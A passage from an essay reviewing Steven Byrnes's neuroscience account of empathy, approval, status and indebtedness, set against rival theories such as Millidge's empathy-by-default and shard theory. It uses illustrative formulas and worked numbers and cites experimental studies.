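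The mechanism requires your feeling-concepts to disconnect fairly completely from your body. If traces of your own fear of Zoe remained, the steering subsystem would register Zoe as afraid. One objection is that people don't notice losing touch with their bodies whenever they see a face. Byrnes replies that people are bad at noticing gaps in attention that last a fraction of a second. That is a fair reply, but it also weakens his introspective evidence for these simulations, which includes feeling proudest at the exact moment he imagines a friend being impressed.

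### Two gates on the update rule

Byrnes presents the mechanism in diagrams. The following formula restates them by adding two switches to the update rule for the spider predictor:

Δw = aη(y − p)z

q = sp

Here z is the activity of a feeling-concept and y is your actual bodily state. The symbols w, p and η mean the same as before. The switch a is 1 while you attend to your own body and 0 otherwise. The switch s is 1 during the social attention reflex and 0 otherwise, and q is the signal that reaches the inborn social circuits.

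| Situation | a | s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| You notice your own distress | 1 | 0 | The predictor learns |
| You notice that Zoe seems distressed | 0 | 1 | The predictor's output reaches the social circuits |
| You imagine tomorrow's visit to the dentist | 0 | 0 | The output can help with planning, but does not count as someone else's feeling |

Suppose your own experience has raised the weight for "distress" to 0.9, and Zoe's sigh activates the concept at a strength of 0.4. The prediction is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, which passes through the open gate. You are calm, so y is 0 and the prediction is wrong about your body. With a learning speed of 0.5 and no gate on learning, this error would reduce the weight to about 0.83, and ten such encounters would reduce it to about 0.39. With the gate on learning, a is 0, so the weight stays at 0.9.

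Without the gate, your own later distress would raise the weight again. But if the predictor also had any input that distinguished Zoe from you, it could learn to cancel its response to Zoe while keeping its response to you.

A reader of Byrnes's work pointed out that the brain could also stop an unpleasant response by getting rid of the thought that causes it. Byrnes replied that the world model learns by prediction, so people cannot unlearn a concept just because it hurts. But they can direct their attention elsewhere, and he thinks they often do, as when someone stops seeing a friend who is always miserable. He finds it harder to explain why anybody pays attention to a suffering friend at all.

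### Does empathy come for free?

The gate on learning would be unnecessary if the overlap between thoughts about oneself and thoughts about others produced lasting concern by itself. Beren Millidge, who works on neuroscience and AI, argues that it does in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023). No animal can experience the reward of every possible situation, so its brain has to learn to predict the reward of new situations from similar ones. A good world model represents pain in much the same way whoever is feeling it, because a completely separate set of concepts for other people would take at least twice the storage and data.

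The predictor will therefore assign some value to another person's pleasure or pain, even if every inborn reward is selfish. Millidge describes this as a generalisation error that evolution then strengthened in some cases, such as parenting, and suppressed in others, such as rivalry.

If Millidge's theory is right, empathy should be common among mammals and stronger towards those who resemble oneself. Millidge cites experiments in which rats became more sensitive to pain after watching another rat receive electric shocks, and others in which rats would not pull a lever for food if doing so shocked another rat. In a study of Israeli and Palestinian adolescents, brain recordings showed an early empathic response to both groups, followed by suppression of the response to the other side. These findings fit Millidge's theory, but they also fit Byrnes's, in which an evolved circuit receives an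 automatic signal and other information changes the reaction.

Byrnes first objected in a comment on Millidge's essay. If seeing someone else eat chocolate makes the predictor expect a reward, the reward doesn't arrive, and the error should teach the predictor to tell watching from eating. He developed the point in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024). Tofu and feta look alike, and you can pick up both with a fork, but nobody who has tasted both likes feta because they like tofu. It is also easy to tell eating tofu yourself, which fills your stomach, from your friend Ahmed eating it, which doesn't.

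Byrnes grants that some spillover happens. A child who loves tofu may feel positive about feta until the first bite, and a baby who likes hugs may briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one. He says the effect would not last five minutes. He gives no measurement, and the actual duration would depend on how many examples the predictor needs, but a person encounters plenty in a lifetime. The overlap in meaning lasts, because both thoughts continue to involve the concept of tofu, and Byrnes's own mechanism uses this overlap.

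One reader defended a different explanation of empathy, arguing that the most efficient way to predict other people is to simulate them with one's own brain, which would produce some of their feelings in oneself. Another reader disagreed, and described winning a strategy game at the last minute and chuckling at the opponent's imagined dismay. This reader had simulated the opponent's feeling but reacted with a very different one. Byrnes agrees that people simulate others by default, but denies that this makes them care about others.

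His reason is that people do not automatically transfer feelings from one thing to a similar one. If you enjoy sliding a fork into tofu, you can expect to enjoy sliding one into feta, but if you pick up tofu only for its taste, you can't infer from that similarity whether you will like feta. Likewise, a person without social instincts might be reminded of their own pain when Ahmed gets punched, then realise that this punch doesn't hurt them.

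In his replies, Millidge agreed that this kind of correction happens a lot, and said that people generally lose empathy with age and experience. He suggested that where a response survives, the brain might pass the signal to another region, which checks whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and then issues a reward or an aversion. Both Millidge and Byrnes therefore think that shared concepts supply a raw signal and that further circuitry can make its effect last. Byrnes has the better argument against spillover as a complete explanation, because a predictor that keeps learning has many chances to correct it.

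They still disagree about why responses fade. Byrnes cringes when he sees someone take an unexpected punch, but thinks he might stop if he saw it every day, mostly because he would learn to direct his attention elsewhere. Millidge objects that people also become less sensitive to other people's pleasant experiences, even though they would have reason to seek those out. This is a problem for Byrnes because a closed learning gate should protect pleasant responses as well as unpleasant ones. He could answer that repetition dulls the response elsewhere in the brain, but that would need separate evidence.

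### Is "she is happy" close enough to "I am happy"?

One reader doubted that the overlap is large enough for the mechanism to work, because even if the thought "she is happy" resembles the thought "I am happy", neither is much like feeling happy. Byrnes answered that "I am juggling" and "you are juggling" are also different thoughts, yet both must involve the concept of juggling, or people could not apply what they know about one to the other. He added that associations work in both directions, so if you have learned from your own experience that pleasure goes with smiling, seeing a smile can activate the concept of pleasure.

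The same reader worried that people could reward themselves all day by imagining that their friends are happy. Byrnes replied that beliefs and current sensations limit what a person can think. Someone at a desk in Boston can't think that they are scuba diving off Madagascar, and someone who knows that Sally is unhappy can't directly think that she is happy, although wishful thinking sometimes succeeds. Byrnes also believes that wishing for Sally's happiness does not activate the relevant concepts in the right way, but he declined to explain publicly why. This leaves a gap, because the mechanism has to separate a belief about someone's feelings from a wish about them.

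A commenter on Millidge's essay raised a deeper doubt, suggesting that people may use one part of the world model to predict their own emotions and another to understand everybody else, and react to others' social behaviour instead of their inner states. Byrnes imagined that Alice has stolen his kettle and burns her fingers on it. He would be pleased even if she were alone and never saw another person again, so her social behaviour can't be what pleases him. He would also care whether a smiling Alice was secretly miserable.

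This is good evidence that people react to what they believe others feel, but it doesn't show that they use the same concepts for others' feelings as for their own. A separate set of concepts for other people's emotions would produce the same pleasure at Alice's burn. But Byrnes's predictor could not use those separate concepts, because it learned only from times when you attended to your own body.

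### Faces and mirror neurons

Inborn circuits might instead detect other people's emotions from outward signs, as in Cannell's account of empathy. He notes that facial expressions, pupil size, blinking and tone of voice reveal emotions. Inborn detectors for these cues could train the brain's learned concepts of what other people feel, by the same proxy matching he proposes for imprinting.

Byrnes doubts that this is the main explanation, partly because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. He also finds it implausible that microexpressions, facial movements so brief that most people never consciously notice them, could trigger strong inborn reactions many times a day for years without people becoming aware of the movements. Other triggers of inborn reactions, such as large spiders, foul smells and balls flying at one's face, are very easy to notice. He thinks microexpressions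 are what remains visible when someone tries to hide an inborn behaviour such as laughing or gagging, and that they need not have evolved as signals.

These arguments count against a system that depends on faces, and especially on hidden expressions. They are weak against an inborn response to a scream or a soothing voice, which blind people can hear and everyone notices. Such responses could exist alongside Byrnes's mechanism, and might help the cortex learn which sounds go with which feelings.

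An inborn face reader would also need expressions to indicate emotions fairly reliably, and psychologists disagree about how reliable they are. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett 2019) reviews the difficulty of inferring emotions from facial movements. Paul Ekman is the best-known defender of the view that there is a small set of basic emotions with characteristic expressions. In *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, Byrnes argues that Barrett and Ekman are each right to reject the view they attribute to the other, and that they disagree less than they think. Byrnes's mechanism avoids much of this dispute because it can use anything you know about Zoe, including that she smiles when she is furious.

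Popular accounts often attribute empathy to mirror neurons, which respond both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another do so. Byrnes avoids the term. He considers it obvious that some neurons respond to juggling no matter who is juggling, but prefers to say that they represent the concept of juggling. He is much more sceptical of the original research claims about special neurons for actions in the frontal lobe. Millidge similarly expects any good world model to develop neurons that respond to an action regardless of who performs it.

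Mirror neurons may not need an inborn design either. In *Where do mirror neurons come from?*, Cecilia Heyes attributes them to ordinary associative learning. People often see and perform the same action at about the same time, which strengthens the connections between the neurons for seeing it and doing it. Similar learning could connect the sight of a smile with the concept of pleasure. But matching activity alone cannot explain why one person's pain causes pity in a friend and satisfaction in an enemy. In Byrnes's account, these reactions come from inborn circuits that receive the signal after it passes through the gate.

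### Why only feelings get through

You can work out whether Zoe can see the moon from where she is standing, or imagine her looking at a saxophone. The steering subsystem can't use either thought, because it has no inborn signal for moons or saxophones, and therefore no ground truth to train a predictor that could find those concepts. It does have signals for arousal, pain and pleasure, and it uses those signals to control the body.

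Byrnes concludes that social instincts can respond directly only to what other people seem to feel, not to what they see or think. Your beliefs about their thoughts matter only when they change which feelings you attribute to those people. When Rita implies that you are stupid, only her apparent displeasure or contempt reaches the steering subsystem. Your knowledge of politics and of Rita helps you recognise that feeling.

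Byrnes says that this restriction matches everyday experience, but Rita's opinion is hard to reconcile with it. Suppose she considers you stupid the way she considers you tall, without contempt, disappointment or amusement. The predictor would then detect no unpleasant feeling. Many people would presumably still mind, so they must attribute some contempt to Rita anyway, expect other people to feel it, or be hurt by something else that the mechanism does not include.

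## From other people's feelings to status and debt

Once someone recognises Rita's contempt, a steering circuit still has to turn that signal into reward or aversion before it can hurt. The same signal should have opposite effects when it comes from a friend and from an enemy. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes proposes a "compassion / spite circuit" that does this. He thinks it also makes people want approval, which would explain much of their pursuit of status. He is less sure of this part of his theory than of the mechanism that supplies the signal, and nobody has located the circuit in a brain.

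### A circuit for compassion and spite

The circuit receives the other person's apparent pleasure or displeasure through the gate that opens when you turn your attention to someone. If you regard that person as a friend, their pleasure feels good to you and their displeasure feels bad. If you regard them as an enemy, the effect reverses, so you resent their happiness and enjoy their suffering. Your own arousal determines how strong the effect is. Byrnes presents all this in diagrams, which the following formula restates:

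r = k·a·f·q

- r is the reward you receive, with negative values for aversion.
- k is the overall strength of the circuit, which differs between people.
- a is your momentary arousal when you notice or think of the person, from 0 to 1.
- f is the friend-or-enemy variable, from −1 for an enemy to +1 for a friend.
- q is the signal that comes through the gate, from −1 for strong displeasure to +1 for strong pleasure.

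The letters a and f had other meanings in the earlier formulas. Suppose that k is 1 and that three people look equally upset:

| Person | a | f | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend from next door | 0.25 | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.10 |
| A rival | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.5 | +0.15 |
| Your boss | 1 | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.30 |

The boss's displeasure hurts three times as much as the friend's because you react to the boss with more arousal, even though you like the friend better. If all three cheered up and q rose to +0.5, each reward would change sign but stay the same size.

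Multiplication is a simplification. Byrnes thinks that very high arousal can be unpleasant by itself, as when someone feels overwhelmed. He also suspects that f consists of two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, like the groups that control hunger and fullness. The effects of friendship and enmity could then differ in ways that are not simply opposite. For example, an extremely negative f would produce an urge to attack at once.

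Byrnes leaves most of the calculation of f to other social instincts, but he suggests one contribution. If someone gives you food when you are hungry, you come to associate them with something good, as you might a sweater or a computer, and this shifts f towards "friend". The food is rewarding for reasons unrelated to friendship, so the explanation is not circular. A learned predictor can then reproduce that value of f whenever you think of the person.

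An experiment on mice shows that a brain can change its evaluation of an individual without changing its record of who that individual is. *From friend to foe* (Mesa, 2026) describes how researchers used a chemical technique to make a docile mouse attack a companion. The victim then avoided the attacker but not other mice it knew. The hippocampal neurons that stored the attacker's identity stayed fairly stable, while their connections to part of the amygdala changed. Weakening those connections erased the learned avoidance. When the researchers activated a mouse's memory of a harmless companion and gave it a shock, it began to avoid that companion too.

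This fits a learned identity with a separate friend-or-foe tag, but the researchers found the change in parts of the learning subsystem and did not identify an inborn variable like f. Dayu Lin, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the study, also pointed out that the mice might avoid only the attacker because they had learned that the others were safe.

People sometimes admire a rival or pity an injured enemy, which seems to contradict the formula. Byrnes replies that f can flip within a second or two as attention moves between aspects of a person. Someone might think of Genghis Khan as an enemy when considering the people he killed, then as a friend when considering his talent for leadership. This is plausible, but unless researchers can measure f separately, some value of f will fit almost any reaction to a person.

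### Why the circuit produces a wish for approval

The circuit has no input for what the other person is thinking about, so if a, f and q are the same, Zoe's pleasure at the weather should reward you as much as her pleasure at something you said. A wish for admiration seems to require something else that distinguishes the two.

Byrnes argues that the circuit is most active when other people are thinking about you. When someone talks to you or stares at you, the social attention reflex may fire once a second or more, and eye contact raises your arousal. If that person is across the street enjoying the sunshine, the reflex may hardly fire at all.

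Suppose that f and q are both 0.5. In a minute of conversation with Zoe, the reflex fires 60 times with arousal at 0.6, so the total reward is 60 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 9. In a minute when she is at the next table in a café, it fires twice with arousal at 0.2, so the total is 0.1. The numbers are invented, but they show how one circuit could reward you far more for Zoe's pleasure when she is dealing with you. Learning then attaches motivation to the idea that predicts these rewards, roughly that Zoe is pleased with you.

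A reader asked how a steering circuit could detect that Zoe is trying to get your attention. Byrnes answered that it doesn't have to, because people have inborn reactions to touch and to loud, high-pitched or nearby sounds, and Zoe has learned from experience how to trigger them. She may also say your name, because a predictor in your brain has learned to react to it.

Approval can also feel good when nobody is present. You may realise that a confusing remark from an hour ago was a compliment and feel pleased. Learned predictors make this possible, as they do for the fear of an unseen spider.

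In *Social drives 1*, from November 2025, Byrnes sorts the circuit's rewards into four kinds:

| | The other person is thinking about you | The other person is thinking about something else |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Approval reward: you want them to like and admire you | Sympathy reward: you want them to be happy |
| Enemy | Provocation reward: you want to pick a fight | Schadenfreude reward: you want them to suffer |

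You may be wrong about what other people feel. Byrnes describes an eight-year-old who begs an adult to watch him win a video game. The adult says he doesn't care, watches anyway and repeats that he doesn't care, and the boy beams. Byrnes suggests that people by default expect others to feel as they would, and that the boy hasn't noticed his mistake. The same default may explain why Rita's low opinion hurts even if she feels no contempt. If you would feel contempt for someone you thought stupid, you are likely to assume she feels it for you.

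### Prestige, pride and norms

Byrnes's second post of that month, *Social drives 2*, traces several motives to approval reward. People seek credit and avoid blame because others have strong feelings about someone who has just helped or harmed them. They seek prestige because people are pleased to see someone they admire. But Byrnes doesn't think prestige is always the goal. If you bring Zoe good news, her pleasure is rewarding by itself, and her higher opinion of you is a bonus. He concedes that a theory centred on prestige would predict roughly the same behaviour.

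Approval reward would also make people follow norms, especially those of the people who matter most to them. Byrnes's example is that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* makes a related argument from outside neuroscience, that approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment since early in human history and so have helped pass on norms.

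Punishing people for breaking norms is harder to explain. A reader pointed out that punishing a liar earns approval only if onlookers already take punishment as a sign that the punisher values honesty. If nobody had ever punished anyone, onlookers could not have learned to see it that way. The reader suspected that some other motive started the practice, particularly for harmless offences such as bad clothes.

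Byrnes replied with an explanation in two steps:

1. Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will buy only one. Beth's preference makes Alice's evening worse, so Alice starts to treat her as an enemy and gets angry. Everyone learns from such quarrels that people get angry at those who do things they dislike.
2. Carol admires Doris, who values honesty. If Carol gets angry at a liar, Doris will infer that Carol values honesty too. Carol expects this, so the idea of getting angry appeals to her.

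The reader found this plausible but wanted to know how f changes in the first step, which Byrnes had not worked out. A rival view avoids this problem by supposing that the mind has machinery specifically for norms. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a system that detects a community's rules, keeps a person's behaviour in line with them and motivates the person to punish violators. This explains enforcement directly, but the system would need a way to recognise a learned rule and its violation, which is another grounding problem.

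The two camps disagree about pride in a similar way. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology describes it as an evolved system that motivates people to do what others will value, to advertise it and to take advantage of their improved standing. Leda Cosmides, a co-author of one study of pride, told Estrada, a writer for the University of California, Santa Barbara, that people can't act blindly and find out afterwards what brings approval. Byrnes's circuit can meet this requirement without a separate system for pride, because imagining a friend's approval brings a faint version of the reward. He thinks people may do this 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. That number is a guess, and much of his evidence comes from introspection.

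His account also has to explain why people follow norms when nobody will find out. Byrnes compares breaking a norm in secret to sitting on a sealed, opaque box with a giant spider inside. You may know that the spider can't escape and still feel anxious. Similarly, a secret offence resembles past offences that someone discovered, so the predictor still produces some aversion. He expects the aversion to weaken if a person keeps getting away with it.

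### The wish to be feared

Some people pursue rank by intimidation, and a circuit that rewards other people's pleasure can't explain that. Psychologists often distinguish two forms of status. According to *Dominance and Prestige*, people seize dominance through fear and coercion, whereas a group freely grants prestige to members with skills or knowledge it values. Groups value different skills, so intelligence may earn respect in a university and strength on a sports team. Zeng, Cheng and Henrich also find growing evidence in *Dominance in Humans* that the two forms are separate.

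Byrnes therefore proposes a second circuit, in which the signal q stands for another person's apparent fear or submission instead of their pleasure. The steering subsystem already has its own signals for fear and submission, so it can use them to train a predictor to find those concepts. Arousal again determines the size of the reward. As with approval, the circuit would be most active when the frightened person is looking at you, so you would learn to want others to fear you in particular. An animal that others fear gets food and mates without having to fight.

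The circuit could misfire if a bully threatens you and a friend together, because your friend's submission would then reward you. Byrnes suggests switching the circuit off whenever you are afraid yourself. In *Social status part 2/2*, he argues that people come to lead because they want others to admire or fear them. He does not propose an inborn drive to lead.

### Did evolution aim at status itself?

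Eli Tyre argued for a more direct connection between inborn motivation and status. *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* starts from the observation that people pursue prestige for decades, in careers that did not exist when humans evolved. The signs of status range from money to military success to scientific citations, yet people recognise them and plan around them. Tyre inferred that evolution had somehow given people a concept of status and connected their motivation to it.

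Tyre later called the post badly written and restated its point more narrowly, as an objection to the claim that evolution can only make people want things close to the senses, such as sweetness. Male sexual preferences fit that claim fairly well, because a man who learns that an attractive woman is infertile does not find her less attractive. But Tyre could not write a similar list of sensory features for status, since people seek prestige even on internet forums where they never see each other's faces.

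Byrnes objected that a person can seek status without having a single concept of it. Suppose Bob wants to sit at the cool kids' table at lunch and dreams at dinner of being a movie star. His steering subsystem may mark both futures as desirable because both contain people who like him, even if nothing in his world model connects the two. Tyre thought such consistent behaviour was evidence of an implicit concept. Byrnes compared Bob to a caveman who consistently pursues food without a concept of eating. The caveman plans carefully to eat meat on some days and vegetables on others, but his culture considers these unrelated activities.

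Byrnes has the stronger argument here. If one inborn circuit rewards many different situations, a person's behaviour will seem to have one target, whether or not the person has a concept of it. The forum example rules out a reward that depends on seeing faces at that moment, but not one that was trained in face-to-face meetings and that learned predictors now extend to written praise.

Tyre's narrower point still holds, since in both accounts people make long-term plans for something abstract. However, Byrnes's explanation depends on the overlap between "I am happy" and "you are happy", so it would not work for an arbitrary concept such as inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how well an individual's genes spread through its own offspring and those of its relatives.

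Tyre also acknowledged the risk of defining "status" after the fact as whatever people turned out to want. One reviewer of the post noted that being groomed is a sign of rank in some primates, but that learning this had not made the reviewer want more grooming. Cases in which approval and standing don't go together would be more informative. Byrnes mentions flattering digital companions, which could make people feel approved of without raising their standing. If people want status itself, they should lose interest when they realise this, but if they want to feel liked, many could become addicted.

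### Debt as an application of the circuit

Byrnes has no detailed theory of debt. When a reader of *Social drives 1* objected that gratitude can feel like a debt rather than like enjoying someone's regard, he sketched two explanations. If Alice helps Bob, Bob comes to see her as more important and more of a friend, so he wants her to be happy. Bob may also realise that unless he returns the favour, Alice will be worse off for having dealt with him and will know it. Byrnes had recently lost sleep over a man who went out of his way to help him and wasted a lot of time doing so. The most painful part was imagining that the man was secretly annoyed.

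The same reasoning applies to a loan, although Byrnes does not discuss one. Suppose Lena has lent you money and you have missed the repayment date. Your world model, which includes what you have learned about loans, deadlines and Lena, leads you to think she is annoyed with you. This activates the concept of annoyance, so q falls to −0.4. If k is 1, a is 0.5 and f is 0.8, the reward is −0.16. When you imagine paying her back, you imagine her pleased, which makes repayment attractive. The steering circuit reacts to Lena's imagined displeasure, as it would if you had forgotten her birthday, so no circuit has to detect the debt itself.

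An inborn concept of exchange would work differently. The unease would come from representing yourself as someone who has taken a benefit and not met the requirement, whatever the lender feels. The two explanations therefore predict different feelings in some cases:

| Situation | If imagined displeasure causes the unease | If an inborn exchange concept causes it |
|---|---|---|
| You owe money to a bank | Little unease beyond fear of penalties, unless you picture a disappointed person | Unease, because you have not met the requirement |
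| The lender has forgotten the loan | Weaker unease | Unchanged |
| The lender is an enemy | No unease, and perhaps some satisfaction | Unchanged |
| A friend spends a day trying to help you and fails | Strong unease | Little, because you received no benefit |

Some of these contrasts are less clear than they look. A defender of the exchange concept could say that it evolved for dealings between individuals and hardly responds to a bank. Byrnes would expect some unease about a forgotten loan, for the same reason that people feel uneasy about secret offences.

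Owing money to an enemy is a better test because f changes sign. Intuition seems to count against the circuit here, since many people would presumably hate to owe money to someone they despise. Byrnes could answer that these people fear the enemy's power over them or the disapproval of onlookers, so an experiment would have to rule out both explanations.

Surveys and games give mixed support to the feeling-based account. Gao, Jolly and colleagues (2024), in *The psychological, computational, and neural foundations of indebtedness*, asked 1,619 people in China about help they had accepted or refused. Of these, 92 percent said that guilt at burdening the helper was a source of indebtedness, and 39 percent said that a sense of obligation caused by the helper's ulterior motives was a source.

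The researchers then ran a game with 108 people who expected 20 seconds of electric shocks. Anonymous helpers appeared to be able to spend up to 20 yuan to shorten the shocks, but a computer had set the amounts. Participants then decided how much of their own 25 yuan to give back. In some rounds, the researchers told them that the helper knew they could repay, and in others that the helper thought they couldn't.

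When helpers supposedly knew that they could be repaid, participants thought the helpers expected more in return and cared less. Participants tended to feel more guilt and gratitude when they thought the helper cared, and more obligation when they thought the helper expected repayment. The obligation fits the idea that people imagine a lender's displeasure at not being repaid. The guilt does not fit that idea, because a helper who thinks repayment is impossible has no reason to be annoyed. It fits sympathy reward better, since the helper has given something up for your sake.

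A replication with 759 American students is harder to reconcile with Byrnes's account. *Revisiting the effects of helper intentions on gratitude and indebtedness* (Chan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) compared kind helpers with selfish ones. The helper's intention explained about 33 percent of the variation in gratitude when people recalled real favours, and 16 percent when they read an invented story. It explained 1 percent or less of the variation in indebtedness. If indebtedness depended on how much you like the helper, a selfish motive should have reduced it, as it did in one earlier study.

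The circuit can accommodate this result if two effects cancel out. Suppose a kind helper has an f of 0.8 and would be slightly disappointed if you gave nothing back, with a q of −0.2. A selfish helper has an f of 0.4 but would be more annoyed, with a q of −0.4. The product of f and q is −0.16 in both cases. The students did think that selfish helpers expected more in return, but expected repayment correlated only weakly with indebtedness, at 0.17, or about 3 percent of the variation. An exchange concept explains the result more simply, because the person has received the same benefit either way.

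Experiments on guilt could help distinguish between the explanations. A reader suggested varying whether anyone could discover an offence and whether the offender could make up for it. Byrnes imagined a child who has broken someone's toy, and varied whether a camera was recording and whether the toy could be mended. He agreed that the child would be most likely to mend it in the case with a camera and a mendable toy, but doubted that this would convince a sceptic, since several theories predict the same result. He generally doubts such experiments because their results can be interpreted in so many ways. His caution is fair, but it also means that his theory has had few tests it could fail.

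### Whose approval matters

People care much more about some people's approval than others'. Byrnes used to think the reward depended on how much you admire the other person. He now thinks it depends on arousal, provided you don't see the person as an enemy. A compliment from a boss you like only mildly can still make you very happy. Byrnes also mentions a nine-year-old who constantly tried to impress his parents but hardly cared about the admiration of a four-year-old who idolised him.

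The child's behaviour fits both versions, because he presumably admired his parents more than he admired the four-year-old. The boss example is better evidence for the new version. Byrnes's preference for Tom Hanks's good opinion over that of a more useful official shows that arousal can't simply measure a person's practical power. Hanks would have to produce more arousal for some other reason, such as fame. Byrnes accepts that many things contribute to arousal, including an inborn reaction to tall people.

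The reasoning risks being circular if the only sign of arousal is that someone's approval matters. Researchers can measure arousal separately through pupil width, which responds within about a second. They could record people's reactions to an intimidating boss and to a gentle teacher they admire, then check whether pupil width or admiration better predicts how much they enjoy each person's praise.

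### Autism and psychopathy

If one circuit produces both compassion and the wish for approval, people with a lot of one should have a lot of the other. Byrnes doubts that they do, and attributes the difference to the situations in which each person's circuit fires. He imagines Phoebe, who barely reacts to people in the distance but reacts strongly to eye contact. Her circuit fires mostly when others are thinking about her, so she learns to want approval more than she learns compassion.

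Byrnes suggests that many autistic people show the opposite pattern. They react strongly even to a voice across the room, but find eye contact so overwhelming that they avoid it. The circuit would then fire mostly when other people are thinking about something else, which would make compassion stronger relative to the wish for approval. He also predicts that people with low arousal, such as extraverts and thrill-seekers, tend to care more about status relative to compassion, but he has not checked this.

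One autistic reader described a different combination, with almost no guilt or concern for others but extreme sensitivity to their opinions. The reader also had difficulty recognising emotions, so Byrnes guessed that they might feel guilt without noticing it. The reader replied that this was only part of the answer, and that years of suppressing painful feelings had probably contributed. A single case can't refute a claim about averages, but the exchange shows that Byrnes needs extra factors to explain individuals.

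His explanation of psychopathy, which he calls sociopathy, is simpler. People with one central type have unusually low arousal. Since a multiplies every reward from the circuit, sympathy and approval both become weak. Hunger does not depend on a in this way, so it keeps its normal strength. This would also explain why some psychopaths readily appeal to other people's pity. Most people limit such appeals because they find it unpleasant to look pitiful, but someone with little approval reward doesn't have that reason to hold back.

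Many psychopaths nevertheless seek power over others. In a comment on *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes attributes this mainly to the separate drive to be feared, which may be strong in some of them. But arousal also multiplies the reward in the circuit behind that drive, so low arousal should weaken both drives. Byrnes would have to suppose that this circuit is unusually strong in these people or depends less on arousal.

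### Why anyone looks at a suffering friend

When a friend suffers, r is negative for as long as you pay attention to them. You can end this by helping, looking away, deciding that the friend is fine, or starting to see them as unimportant or as an enemy. Looking away is usually the easiest. Byrnes thinks people do all of these things, yet many stay with a suffering friend.

Part of his explanation is approval reward. People like to think of themselves as compassionate because others would admire them for it, and this can outweigh the unpleasantness of seeing someone suffer. Suppose your friend's suffering gives you a reward of -0.2 and imagined approval for staying adds 0.3. Staying then gives you a total of 0.1, compared with 0 for looking away. This may also explain why people often feel better after helping than they did before they noticed the problem, since sympathy alone should only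 bring them back to where they started.

Byrnes adds that anxiety can hold attention on something unpleasant, and that love and a general drive to think about other people may also keep it there. These additions are reasonable, but they mean the compassion circuit alone does not produce reliable compassion. He also expects more intense distress to make escape more attractive, just as someone might pick up one piece of litter in a park but leave if rubbish covered the ground.

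Researchers could test the role of approval by varying whether people believe anyone can see how they respond to a suffering stranger. If Byrnes is right, people who think no one can see them should look away more often. The difference might be small, because on his account they would still imagine what others would think.

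## Whether abstract values need any inborn trigger

Perhaps no steering circuit responds to status or debt, even indirectly through another person's pleasure or annoyance. On this view, inborn reward covers food, warmth, touch, pain and little else. People care about rank because thoughts of rank have led to those things, directly or through intermediate steps. The genome then doesn't have to encode a way to identify learned concepts, and most of the grounding problem disappears.

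### How an idea acquires value

Animals will work to hear a sound that has reliably come before food. The usual explanation is that the sound has acquired value of its own, by a rule that machine learning researchers also use:

ΔV = η(r + γV′ − V)

V is the current value of a situation, r is any inborn reward in it, and V′ is the value of the next situation. As before, η is the learning speed. The number γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A situation with no inborn reward can therefore still gain value from what follows it.

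Imagine a child called Nora, whose mother says "clever girl" in a warm voice and then hugs her. Suppose that a hug has an inborn reward of 1, that η is 0.5 and that γ is 0.9. Praise is worth 0.45 to Nora after the first hug, 0.675 after the second, and eventually about 0.9. Other things then gain value from praise:

| What Nora experiences | What it leads to | Value it approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | a hug | 0.90 |
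| Reading aloud well | praise | 0.81 |
| A place in the top reading group | chances to read aloud well | 0.73 |

The value attaches to whatever is active in Nora's world model at the time, including the kitchen, her mother's tone and the idea that somebody thinks well of her. Of these, only the idea is also active when a teacher praises her or writes a star on her work, so most of the value attaches to it, much as most of the fear attached to the concept of a spider. At fifteen, Nora hears that her school ranks its pupils. She recognises a high rank as another way of being well thought of and wants one, even though she has never been hugged for a ranking.

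Debt could become unpleasant in the same way. A child who keeps a borrowed toy faces shouting, a cross parent and a friend who won't lend again, but gets smiles and another loan for returning it. A child who has heard "debt" alongside "shame" and "ruin" may also dislike the idea before ever owing anything. One commenter on this kind of theory argued that people learn most of their values this way, through webs of associated words that inborn drives anchor only at the edges.

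It is difficult to explain why praise keeps its value. If the hugs stop and nothing replaces them, the same rule cuts the value of praise from 0.9 to 0.45 after one unrewarded compliment and to about 0.06 after four. Real learning may be much slower, but adults have had decades of unrewarded compliments.

A defender can answer that new benefits replace the old ones. By the time Nora's mother stops hugging her for reading, praise brings friends, invitations and help with homework. These benefits arrive irregularly, so one compliment that brings no benefit does little to weaken her association between praise and benefits. She also chooses friends and hobbies that bring her praise, which maintains the association.

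Byrnes has proposed a rule that makes this answer harder to accept. He thinks a person wants something only if an inborn reward has regularly followed it within about a second, and still does, or if the person is consciously pursuing a further goal. People rarely think about the long-term benefits of esteem while enjoying a compliment, so he infers that feeling admired must lead to immediate reward. But he also allows that the reward can come from a steering circuit that defers to a learned predictor. A predictor of comfort, trained on hugs, might respond to praise and make Nora feel comforted at once. She would then get an immediate reward without an inborn response to approval, so Byrnes's rule doesn't exclude every version of the learned account.

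### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed this line of thought into shard theory in 2022. They wrote that human values are sets of context-dependent decision-making habits that grow out of crude inborn reward, not "an incredibly complicated, genetically hard-coded set of drives." The theory assumes that most brain circuits learn from scratch, that the brain learns by predicting its input, and that reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it.

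A "shard" is an influence on decisions that past rewards created and certain situations activate. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Berkeley research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile activates a person's reward circuitry, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. Those thoughts become more likely in similar situations, and the person now has a friendship shard. The value is part of how the person has learned to make decisions, so no steering circuit has to recognise friendship.

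People share a small set of inborn rewards, and nearly everyone grows up among caregivers, playmates and rivals. Pope and Turner therefore expect people to develop broadly similar values without a genetic description of any of them. They are also interested in this reasoning as a guide to AI. When Pope appeared on the podcast AXRP (2023), its host described shard theory as a perspective focused on what AI training and human learning within a lifetime have in common.

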